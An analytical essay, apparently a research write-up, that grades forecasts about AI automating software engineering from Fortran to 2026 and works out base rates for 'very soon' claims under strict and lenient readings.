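Whether Fortran met Brooks's threshold depends on the unit of measurement, just as the share of code written by AI does. Fortran cut programming costs by a factor of four, which falls short. But Backus also reported that it had often cut the time from start to finish by a factor of ten, which would meet the threshold.

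Brooks's prediction ran only to 1996, so its accuracy doesn't show that a tenfold gain is impossible now. A similar prediction for the ten years from 2023 would be much less certain. Dario Amodei has already claimed a gain of that size at Anthropic, though his staff's estimates were much lower.

### Was the field always over-optimistic?

A common argument against today's predictions is that AI researchers have always promised too much. Muehlhauser tested this by reading histories of the field and looking up many of the original forecasts. He focused mainly on human-level AI, a broader goal than automatic programming.

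He concluded that the hype was greatest between 1956 and 1973. In 1957, for example, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the prediction. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to take over scientific research would arrive in 1978. By 1970, he estimated that a machine far cleverer than any person would arrive in about 1994, 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

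After about 1973, though, few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Some were useful, and one saved the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Senior researchers were also warning each other about hype. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott said that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter", a collapse in support for the field.

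Some of the most famous predictions are unreliable as evidence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

A survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, published in 1973, is better evidence of what the field believed. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The typical researcher was much more cautious than Simon or the *Life* article. But a majority were still too optimistic, because no system clearly matched an adult in all areas by the time the 50 years ended in the early 2020s.

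Muehlhauser also warns against drawing conclusions from the best-known collection of AI forecasts. About 70% of its 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, one close-knit group of futurists and one series of interviews. Most early papers on AI gave no date at all, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to publish one. A failure rate calculated from the predictions people still quote will probably be too high, because wild predictions are more memorable than cautious ones.

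Muehlhauser thinks the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was largely right in 1965 about the limits of that decade's AI methods, and for roughly the right reasons. But he isn't sure he would have recognised this at the time, since the experts mostly ignored Dreyfus. The programmers who doubted Fortran would also have sounded convincing, and they were wrong about its speed.

### What carries over to learned systems

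Fortran's compiler and The Last One followed rules that people wrote, whereas a coding agent's abilities come mostly from training on examples. The failures of the 1980s are therefore weaker evidence about agents. Somebody would have had to write more menus for The Last One to do more, but AI coding tools have gone from completing lines to translating whole programs without anyone writing a rule for each new kind of task.

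It also weakens the argument in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* that each new tool took over a chore and left people to decide what the software should do. The older tools could not attempt that decision. Agents make small decisions of this kind whenever they fill in what a request leaves out, so the disagreement now is about how well they make them.

The forecasters' mistakes are more likely to carry over, since they don't depend on how the technology works. The Fortran team was roughly right about how much labour a compiler would save, far too optimistic about when it would be ready, and wrong that debugging would nearly disappear. Amodei's 90% claim was also too early but right about the direction. Fortran's lateness ratio of 4.5 comes from a single project, which is too little evidence for adjusting the dates in other forecasts. But Fortran's history is a good reason to judge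 predictions that AI will write the code separately from predictions that nobody will have to check it.

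## Claims from 2023 to 2026 and how they came out

Half of the older claims about automatic programming had no date. Since 2023, speakers have more often named a month or year, which makes their claims easier to score. But they still tend not to say whose work they mean or how often the system must be correct, so most of the claims below need both a strict and a lenient verdict.

The verdicts are as of early November 2026. The wording of the claims by Taelin, Schmidt, Mostaque, Schrittwieser and Lunt, and of Marcus's 2025 claim, comes from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly round-up that quotes forecasts and grades those that have come due. Wording without quotation marks is a paraphrase. For sceptics' predictions that AI won't do something, the strict reading is the one that is easiest to prove wrong.

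| When and who | Claim | Deadline | Strict verdict | Lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Gary Marcus, scientist and critic of generative AI | In 2029 AI still won't "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description. | 31 December 2029 | Open | Can hardly fail |
| 2024, Victor Taelin, programmer | His company will have "an algorithm capable of proving theorems in a proof assistant as competently as myself". | 31 December 2025 | False | False |
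| December 2024, Miles Brundage, AI policy researcher | AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks set by Marcus. | 31 December 2027 | Open | Open |
| January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | The year will bring an agent about as able as a good mid-level engineer. | 31 December 2025 | False | Arguably true |
| January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents will join the workforce in 2025. | 31 December 2025 | False | True of coding agents |
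| 2025, Marcus | "No single system will solve more than 4" of the same ten tasks by the end of the year. | 31 December 2025 | True | True |
| March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months. | 10 September 2025 | False | Possibly true |
| April 2025, Zuckerberg | In 12 to 18 months, "most of the code that's going toward these efforts is written by AI". | 29 October 2026 | Unresolved | Probably true |
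| 2025, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | AI-based "world-class programmers" will probably appear "within the next one or two years". | A date in 2027 | Open | True |
| 2025, Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | AI will probably do any job at a screen "better, faster, and cheaper by next year". | 31 December 2026 | Open | Open |
| 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, AI researcher | By mid-2026, models will be able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)". | 30 June 2026 | False | True |
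| 2025, Taylor Lunt, programmer and blogger | "AI will not substantially speed up software development projects" by the end of 2027. | 31 December 2027 | Already false | Open |
| October 2025, OpenAI | It aims to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. | 30 September 2026 | Not established | True |
| November 2025, Adam Wolff, Anthropic | Perhaps by mid-2026, "we won't bother to check generated code". | 30 June 2026 | False | True of some teams |
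| January 2026, Amodei | AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work. | 20 January 2027 | Open | Open |
| August 2026, Elon Musk | AI will surpass people at any purely digital task, including coding, by the end of 2027. | 31 December 2027 | Open | Open |

Some well-known statements aren't in the table because they have no deadline. HNGN's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could make software engineers obsolete within 12 months* (2026) quotes Ryan Dahl, creator of the programming tool Node.js, as saying "The era of humans writing code is over". It also reports that Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, advised developers to start considering other livelihoods.

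Taelin's claim is a good example of one that can be scored. He named the company and the year, used his own skill with a proof assistant (software for checking mathematical proofs) as the standard, and offered to bet up to "100k". Taylor could therefore mark it false without interpreting it.

### A full day's work

METR's time horizon measures almost exactly what Schrittwieser described, so his claim can be scored by checking whether any model's horizon had reached eight hours by 30 June 2026. He didn't specify a success rate, and the claim is true at one rate and false at another.

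At a 50% success rate, the prediction came true roughly four months early. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could complete half of tasks that take people about 12 hours. The estimate is rough because METR has few tasks that long, but even Alexander Barry's lower estimate of nine hours meets the prediction.

The claim failed at 80% success. The best horizon in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. It would have had to grow by a factor of 2.6, or about 1.4 doublings, in the few remaining weeks to reach eight hours.

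METR's curve gives an idea of what the 50% reading would mean in an office. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the curve is about as steep as the one for Opus 4.5 (β = 0.58), the chance of success on an eight-hour task is:

p = 1 / (1 + (8/12)^0.58) = 0.56

A manager who gave the model one such task every day would get fewer than three good results in a five-day week, and would have to check which ones they were. At 80%, four out of five would be good. Most people who heard that a new employee could work for full days would expect at least 80%. But researchers usually quote METR's 50% figure, and Schrittwieser may well have had it in mind, so the lenient reading is fair.

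He also said "autonomously", which METR's tasks test only in part, because they are chosen so that someone can mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from real work done with the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The agents therefore completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without intervention, whatever their success rate. Some researchers may have intervened because they were impatient or had changed their minds, rather than because the agent needed help.

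Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) used OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate how long agents can work. He found that the length of task agents could complete at 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This evidence suggests that Schrittwieser's claim is further from true in ordinary work than on METR's tasks.

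On an even more generous reading, a model only has to keep running for eight hours. Boris Cherny's agents ran for days or weeks, and the port of Bun took 11 days. But an agent could run all day on a job that a person would finish in ten minutes, and Jarred Sumner spent most of those 11 days watching for problems.

### Zuckerberg, Altman and Schmidt

In January 2025, Zuckerberg predicted that the year would bring an AI agent with roughly the abilities of a good mid-level engineer, which is the claim in the table. He also made a much less ambitious claim. Fortune (2025) reported that he was building an "AI engineer" that would start contributing code to Meta's research and development, which almost any coding tool would do.

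METR's study of maintainers, which covered models released up to September 2025, is strong evidence against the strict reading. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, and most of these were small jobs that a good mid-level engineer should be able to handle.

METR's timed tasks give the lenient reading some support. On those tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a much longer 50% horizon than the people METR timed. But the comparison overstates the model's advantage, for the reasons given under *Choosing a standard of reliability*.

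Zuckerberg's April claim was narrower than the headlines suggested. In the interview published as Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he said that Meta was building coding and research agents to advance its work on Llama, its family of AI models, and "these efforts" in his claim referred to that work. The page's subtitle broadened this to "most Meta code", and Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* did the same. Meta's code also includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which he had not mentioned.

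He also set a condition that many reports gave less prominence. He said he meant an agent, not autocomplete, that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than "the average very good person on the team already". This makes his claim partly about quality, unlike Amodei's 90% prediction.

The 18 months ended on 29 October 2026. Meta's internal targets are the most detailed evidence about its code. According to People Matters, the Meta organisation responsible for Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger wanted 65% of its engineers to write more than 75% of their code with AI tools in the first half of 2026. The organisation could have met this target without using AI for most of its code. If every engineer wrote the same amount, 65% of them used AI for just over 75% of their code, and the rest didn't use it at all, about 49% of the code (0.65 × 0.75) would have been written with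 AI.

Meta's Scalable Machine Learning division, which builds AI infrastructure, does work closer to what Zuckerberg was talking about. It aimed for 50% to 80% AI-assisted code by February 2026, but Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* quotes a senior engineering manager there as saying "We are not tracking this via metrics". "AI-assisted" could also include the autocomplete that Zuckerberg had excluded.

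Agents were probably writing most of the code for Meta's AI research by the deadline, given these targets and the shares that other AI developers report. That would satisfy the lenient reading. The strict reading also requires the code to be better than a very good engineer's, and Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* notes that Meta has not disclosed how it measures the quality of AI-assisted code.

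Whether Altman's claim about the workforce came true depends on what counts as joining it. Agents did not take on whole jobs in 2025 as new employees do, but many companies started giving coding agents tasks they would previously have given to staff. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent forecasts and has language models check its verdicts, marks the claim as missed. That single verdict does not show that coding agents came much closer to fulfilling the claim than agents for most other kinds of work.

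A prediction can also be read so leniently that we learn little when it comes true. If a "world-class programmer" is one that wins programming contests, Schmidt was right almost immediately, since AI reached gold-medal level at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, in 2025. Contest problems are short, precisely stated and easy to mark. A world-class programmer at a software company would also have to design a large system and keep it working for years. By that standard, Schmidt's prediction has until some time in 2027 to come true.

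### When people stop checking

Wolff's prediction is the only one in the table directly about the end of checking. Taken literally, it can't fail, because he said "perhaps". The verdicts in the table apply to the prediction without that word, which is a firmer claim than he made.

His strict reading covers programmers in general and was false at the end of June 2026. At the company studied by He and colleagues, people were still reviewing 68% of changes in April. Review was also normal at the organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which came out in October. In January, Amodei quoted engineers at Anthropic as saying that they let the model write the code and then edited it, which suggests that even they were still reading the code.

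On the lenient reading, "we" means some leading teams. Justin McCarthy's team already forbade human review, and Sumner's port went into use without anyone reading all of it. At Meta, AI-written changes that only AI had reviewed were "very common" across the company's code in 2026, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter.

However, that newsletter was explaining an outage at Meta, and the change behind it looked like one of these. Its account comes from conversations with Meta staff, who also blamed cuts to the team that would normally have noticed the problem, so the outage doesn't show that AI review is generally worse than human review. But Wolff had compared AI's code to the output of a compiler, which people leave unread because they trust it. Meta's engineers seem to have stopped reading some changes before they had good reason to trust the code. Meta therefore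 counts in Wolff's favour only if a scorer looks at the engineers' behaviour and ignores his reason.

### A company marks its own work

OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern is the clearest case of a company announcing success on time. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) reported that Altman discussed two goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.

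In that announcement, OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people choose the tasks, and a system can still qualify if they often have to step in, since human interns need help too.

A stricter scorer would want an independent measure of how often the agents succeed at tasks that take a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded, and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Its intervention figure covers tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so tasks of several days would presumably need even more.

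Researchers' behaviour is some of the better evidence in OpenAI's favour. They posted less often in one of the main channels for getting technical help from other teams, and one team stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because attendance had fallen. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Researchers would be unlikely to stop asking their colleagues unless the agents gave them useful answers, though fixing a broken experiment is only a small part of research.

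OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spent all day on a failed experiment would raise the figure as much as one whose experiment succeeded.

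OpenAI's goal also differs from a forecast because the company could add staff and computing power if it fell behind, and it decided what would count as an intern. Reaching the goal on time is evidence of real progress, but weaker evidence of how well OpenAI predicts events it doesn't control.

### The sceptics on the same terms

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed on a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage, who had recently left an AI policy job at OpenAI, expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the deadline, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

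Brundage risks ten dollars to win one, so he would need to be at least 91% confident to expect to come out ahead. As of January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave him only a 17% chance of winning. Marcus and Brundage warned in a note that the bet's odds reflect Brundage's confidence and shouldn't be read as doubt on Marcus's part.

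The terms are unusually thorough, and few claims by company executives come with anything similar. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide the outcome and can take months to do so. The judges will ask whether a task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if nobody has tried it.

But the bet will show little about how well AI can code, because only one of the ten tasks is about programming. Four others are at the limits of what the best people can do: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI would have to manage at least two of those four to reach eight, so Brundage could lose even if AI wrote perfect software.

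Using the same list, Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks in 2025. Taylor thought AI could perhaps do the one about understanding a novel, but not any four. Marcus deserves the usual credit for a correct prediction, though this one was fairly safe. Most Metaculus forecasters expected AI to do fewer than eight even by the end of 2027, so few people can have expected it to do five within a year.

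The programming task first appeared in a bet that Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered to Elon Musk. AI would have to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or conversations with a non-expert. Joining code from existing libraries would not count.

The trouble with this test is the term "bug-free". Suppose each line has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a bug, independently of the others. A 10,000-line program then has a 37% chance of having none. To raise that to 90%, the bug rate would have to fall to about one in every 95,000 lines. Running the program could not confirm that it was bug-free, because a bug may appear only in circumstances no tester has thought of. Human programmers would probably fail this test, so AI could become more reliable than they are and still fail it.

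Mantic's prediction market *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* faced the same problem. Its rules call for code that is "reasonably" free of bugs, because "bug-free" was judged untestable. On those terms, the market gave AI an 80% chance in July 2025 of succeeding by the end of 2029. Marcus can hardly lose if "bug-free" is taken literally, but he could easily lose under the market's wording. The port of Bun doesn't count under either wording, because the agents translated an existing program and didn't have to work out from a description what it should do.

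In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt made a broader sceptical forecast that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. This is already false if it means that no project will go much faster, because Sumner ported Bun in 11 days, a job he thought would take a small team a year. If it means that ordinary projects won't go much faster, it is still unresolved, but some evidence supports it. Developers in the study by Demirer and colleagues wrote far more code with AI, but published only 30% more releases.

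Lunt left "substantially" undefined, but said that AI made his own programming less than 25% more productive. If he had used 25% as the threshold, the 30% rise in releases might already count against him, although more releases don't necessarily mean each project finishes sooner. One of his examples is much easier to score. He predicts that by July 2027, nobody will be able to make a video game of 2025 quality in one month.

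His reasoning has held up less well than his forecast. He expected language models to plateau, but METR's time horizons kept rising in the first half of 2026. He did predict that AI would stay on task much longer without supervision, especially on simple, well-specified tasks, and that has largely happened.

### Two assessments from late 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published on 24 October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd assessed forecasts made over the previous 18 months. He argues that nearly everyone expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The exceptions were mostly leaders of AI companies, whom he considers only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

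Amodei's 90% fits Todd's rule if it refers to Anthropic, where AI's share of merged code had passed 80% after about 14 months. It doesn't fit if the claim was about the whole industry, because Google was still reporting 75%. Applying the rule also involves judging when something has happened, and for most of the claims in the table, the answer depends on whether the claim is read leniently or strictly.

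Todd argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he has some stake in concluding that sceptics underestimated progress. But he says he underestimated it too, and that his figures for the end of 2026 were too low.

Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion a few weeks later, that influential forecasts had greatly overestimated what AI can do in real work. He used data from OpenAI and Google, and little from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures of the same quality. The two assessments can be reconciled, because a model can gain an ability roughly when its makers predicted while its users still have to step in on most long tasks, as happened with Schrittwieser's claim.

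### The claims still open

Mostaque's deadline, the end of December 2026, is the nearest. AI would have to be better, faster and cheaper than people at every job done at a screen, and the continuing need for intervention at OpenAI suggests that it will fall short. Musk's claim is similar, but its deadline is a year later. In the exchange reported in Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End*, he named research, legal work and accounting among other fields, so success at coding alone would not be enough. In 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, a prediction that Taylor judged mostly false.

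Amodei's claim at Davos is more specific. *Anthropic CEO's chilling prediction* (Sengupta) quotes him as saying "I think… I don't know… we might be six to twelve months away" from a model doing most or all of what software engineers do from start to finish. He added that there was a lot of uncertainty. HNGN nevertheless wrote that he "did not frame his remarks as speculation". *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) put the claim in terms of engineers becoming extinct, although Amodei was talking about the work a model would do, not how many people would have jobs.

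Whether AI does "most" of the work will depend heavily on whether people can trust it to check code as well as write it. Suppose an engineer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, 12 hours testing, fixing and reviewing it, and 16 hours deciding what to build and discussing it with other people. An AI system that writes all the code does 30% of the job, and one that also tests, fixes and reviews it does 60%.

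Because the deadline of 20 January 2027 hasn't passed, a scorer can still write down both readings before knowing the result:

- **Strict:** at more than half of large software companies, agents take most of the tasks that engineers were doing in January 2026 from the request to the released product, without an engineer reading the code.
- **Lenient:** at Anthropic, agents do the same for most such tasks, but an engineer may review and approve the result.

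The strict reading looks very unlikely to come true in the time left, since most companies still review their code. The lenient reading is harder to judge. In October 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #190* that the amount of code written at Anthropic was still growing exponentially, and that the company had built its own replacement for GitHub to manage it. But to settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish how many tasks were finished and how much its engineers had done on each.

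## Working out a base rate for "very soon" claims

Before calculating a base rate (the share of claims that came true on time) from the sixteen claims in the last table, a scorer has to decide which claims are comparable and how to count the ones that are still open. Even then, the rate for the same small group can be about 13% on strict readings and almost 80% on lenient ones.

### Choosing the claims

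A "very soon" claim is one that puts a milestone within 18 months of the statement. To find the base rate for such claims:

1. Write down which claims to include and where to look for them, before checking any outcomes.
2. List every claim that fits.
3. If a speaker repeats a claim, count it once, from the date of the first statement.
4. Give each claim a strict and a lenient verdict as of its deadline.
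5. Leave open claims out of the hit rate, but keep them for measuring delay.
6. Calculate the strict and lenient rates separately.

The rule for inclusion is set before scoring because a scorer who knows the outcomes can bias the result unintentionally. One reason to exclude Adam Wolff's prediction that checking would end is that he said "perhaps". *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) excluded forecasts that used such vague terms. But excluding Wolff's prediction would remove a miss under the strict reading. OpenAI's research intern could also be excluded because it was a company goal, though that would remove a hit under the lenient reading.

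Repeated claims can distort the rate badly. If the Fortran team's repeated six-month estimate were counted once a month, it would score six hits in 27, or 22%, even though there was only one compiler and it was late. Using the first date also prevents speakers from avoiding a miss by moving the deadline. According to Taylor, Elon Musk said in 2025 that digital superintelligence might come that year and otherwise "next year for sure". If this was the same claim he had made in 2024, its deadline was the end of 2025.

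A claim stays out of the hit rate until its deadline passes, even if it has already come true, because a claim can succeed early but can't fail until its deadline. Suppose ten people each predict that a different milestone will arrive within 18 months, and three of the milestones arrive within a year. If the scorer counts only the claims settled by then, the hit rate is 100%.

### Three ways a list can mislead

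Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 people, with one failed prediction for each. Its headline is that in the last ten years "12 of 29 named forecasters" set deadlines that passed unmet. That 41% is the share of the failures that were recent, not a failure rate. Another version of the list has 23 people and also no successes. A list of only failures can't yield a rate, because it would look the same whether these people were wrong once in their careers or every week. A scorer can still use it to find forecasters, whose other predictions may include some successes.

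A list of predictions that includes the correct ones can still over-represent bold claims, as Muehlhauser warned about old AI forecasts. Taylor notes that people who make notable predictions about the near term are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, says optimists are also more likely to become experts. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code became famous, while few people remember Arvind Krishna's estimate of 20–30%.

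Suppose 20 people make bold predictions, of which 10% come true, and 80 make cautious ones, of which 60% come true. The overall rate is 50%. If newspapers quote 15 of the bold predictions and five of the cautious ones, the expected rate among those quoted is about 22%. That figure would understate the field's accuracy, but it might be the right one to use when judging another prediction from a newspaper.

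Milestones that arrive early are easy to overlook. Julian Schrittwieser's claim about full working days fell due in June 2026, but a model had met its lenient reading over four months earlier, so no event on the due date reminded people of the claim. Scorers can also notice an early hit and then decide that the forecaster must have meant something else. One 1964 forecast was that the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka dated from 1942, so Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast. Someone who sees that AI already wins programming contests may similarly decide that Eric Schmidt meant something harder by "world-class programmers". That may be correct, but the claim is then scored as open instead of as an early hit.

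A scorer can reduce all three biases by collecting claims when people make them, before anyone knows which will be memorable. Taylor does this every year, though Taylor calls even that collection a "convenience sample".

### The rate for recent claims

The verdicts on the sixteen recent claims are already known, so it is too late to choose a selection rule without seeing them. The next best option is a mechanical rule that leaves little room for choice. The rule used here includes every claim in the table that something will arrive within 18 months. If a claim gives a range, the end of the range is used. If only the year of a statement is known, it is counted as made on 1 July.

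This rule removes the three sceptical predictions, along with Miles Brundage's three-year bet and Schmidt's claim, which allowed up to two years. Of the eleven that remain, three are still open (Emad Mostaque's, Musk's and the one Amodei made at Davos) and eight have come due. Mark Zuckerberg made two of those eight, but they concern different milestones.

On the strict readings, six of the eight were false and none was clearly true. The other two, Zuckerberg's claim about Meta's code and OpenAI's research intern, remain unsettled. No hits in six would give a rate of 0%, which would mean that such claims never come true, and six cases can't show that. A standard correction adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss:

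rate = (hits + 1) / (claims + 2)

This is the average estimate for someone who began by thinking every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. For the six settled claims, it gives 1/8, or 12.5%.

Under the same starting assumption, after no hits in six claims, the chance that the true rate is higher than r is (1 − r)^7. That chance is 95% when r is a little under 1% and 5% when r is 35%, so the 90% interval runs from about 1% to 35%.

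If both unsettled claims turn out to be false, the estimate falls to 10%. If one turns out to be true, the record is one hit in eight, and the estimate is (1 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 20%, with a 90% interval of about 4% to 43%. The interval comes from a beta distribution with parameters equal to hits plus one and misses plus one, here 2 and 8. Most spreadsheet programs have a function for calculating it.

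Under the lenient readings, by contrast, six claims were true or probably true, Victor Taelin's was false, and Amodei's 90% is unsettled because nobody has counted all the useful code at Anthropic. Six hits in seven give an estimated base rate of 7/9, or 78%, with an interval from 53% to 95%.

In most of these cases, something like the predicted event did happen on time, but in fewer places or less reliably than the wording implied. A team deciding whether to stop reviewing code should use the strict rate, since it can't rely on success at another company or in half of all attempts. Someone deciding whether to pay attention to coding agents at all would learn more from the lenient rate.

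Both intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes the claims are independent, but nearly all of them depended on how fast coding agents improved in 2025 and 2026, so a single breakthrough could have turned several misses into hits.

A separate rate for each of the four kinds of prediction would be better, but there are too few claims. Wolff's is the only one about the end of review, and it missed. That gives an estimated rate of 1/3, with an interval from about 3% to 78%, which is hardly more informative than having no data.

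### Changing the comparison group

Someone judging a statement by Amodei or Sam Altman might want to compare it only with claims by AI companies and their leaders. Five of the eight claims qualify. Three of those are settled on the strict reading, and all three were false. The estimate is then 1/5, or 20%, which is higher than for the whole group because the imaginary hit counts for more when there are fewer real claims.

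A wider group would be all near-term claims about AI. Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 and marked one correct, one partly correct and ten false. The correct one was Gary Marcus's sceptical prediction. One of the false ones was Taylor's own, which underestimated AI by predicting that it would still fail some word puzzle that is easy for people. From these results, the formula gives a base rate of 14%.

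State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the same broad category. The report is a yearly review of the field that makes predictions and grades them a year later. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions since 2018. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

The gap between 14% and 48% comes mostly from what people chose to predict. Taylor's collection includes claims that AI would soon replace half of all white-collar workers and solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The State of AI Report also predicted stock market listings, regulators' investigations and several things that would barely change, such as the chip maker NVIDIA's position against its rivals. The report also grades its own predictions, sometimes generously. It counted a prediction that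 someone would build a language model with ten trillion parameters as correct because Microsoft had demonstrated that it could train models of that size.

The widest group is forecasts about technology in general. Mullins checked 128 of them, all looking at least ten years ahead, and found that 47 succeeded, or 37%.

| Comparison group | Hits | Estimated rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent "very soon" claims, strict | 0 of 6 | 12.5% | 1% to 35% |
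| Recent "very soon" claims, lenient | 6 of 7 | 78% | 53% to 95% |
| The same, AI companies and their leaders only, strict | 0 of 3 | 20% | 1% to 53% |
| Taylor's graded claims about 2025 | 1 of 12 | 14% | 3% to 32% |
| State of AI Report, partial hits counted as misses | 33 of 69 | 48% | 38% to 58% |
| Mullins's technology forecasts | 47 of 128 | 37% | 30% to 44% |

The larger groups have narrower intervals but aren't necessarily better guides to the next claim, because the interval reflects only the number of claims in a group, not how closely they resemble the next one. Rates also differ widely between forecasters. Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3% and found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score.

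The recent "very soon" claims are the closest match for a new claim by an AI company about reliable code, though there are few of them. The State of AI Report shows that one-year predictions about AI come true about half the time when the forecaster picks less dramatic events.

### What studies of older forecasts measured

Mullins's 37% is the share of forecasts whose event happened within 30% of the predicted time, early or late. A milestone due in ten years therefore counts as a hit if it takes 13 years and a miss if it takes six. A base rate for deadlines would score both cases the opposite way, so the 37% isn't quite the share of forecasts that came true by their deadline.

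Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, put the success rate at 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% beyond that. Mullins, who looked at economics, population and other subjects as well as technology, found no such decline, with success rates between 33% and 37% whether the forecast looked ten years ahead or more than twenty. So it isn't clear that a short deadline makes a forecast more likely to succeed, and we can't learn much from either study about deadlines of a few months.

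Kott and Perconti's own results were far better. They had ten senior US Army scientists grade 81 predictions about the weapons of 2020, taken from 1990s publications, including a novel. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) puts the accuracy at 76% or better. But they counted a prediction as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a fully tested system, had one on sale or was using one experimentally, and they also gave partial credit. This scoring is lenient, much like counting Wolff's prediction as true because a few teams have stopped checking their code.

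Forecasts about computing seem to be more accurate than most. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, looked at 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967. Fewer than half had come true by 2000, but about 80% of those on computers and communication had. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why. It may be because computing power grew at a steady rate for decades, which made it easier to extrapolate. There is no comparably long record of how often AI-written code is correct.

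Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on expert opinion were the most likely to come true eventually, while forecasts based on quantitative methods were best on timing. That fits the recent claims about AI, which were often right about the direction and wrong about the date. Mullins found that quantitative forecasts also did better overall, with a 48% success rate for those based on quantitative trends and 16% for those based on expert opinion. However, nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study, so the gap may be due more to that study than to expert forecasting in general.

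Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's work, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that such studies teach us little. He points out that most old forecasts state no confidence level, so nobody can check their calibration. The studies also rarely show how hard the predictions were, and anyone can build up a good record with easy ones, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion.

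Mullins compared the forecasts with random guesses, which would supposedly succeed 21% of the time, and reported that every method did better. But expert opinion scored 17% in that comparison. The statistical test failed to show that expert opinion was worse than guessing, which isn't evidence that it was better. Muehlhauser didn't find the random-guess model convincing.

### Predictions of human-level AI

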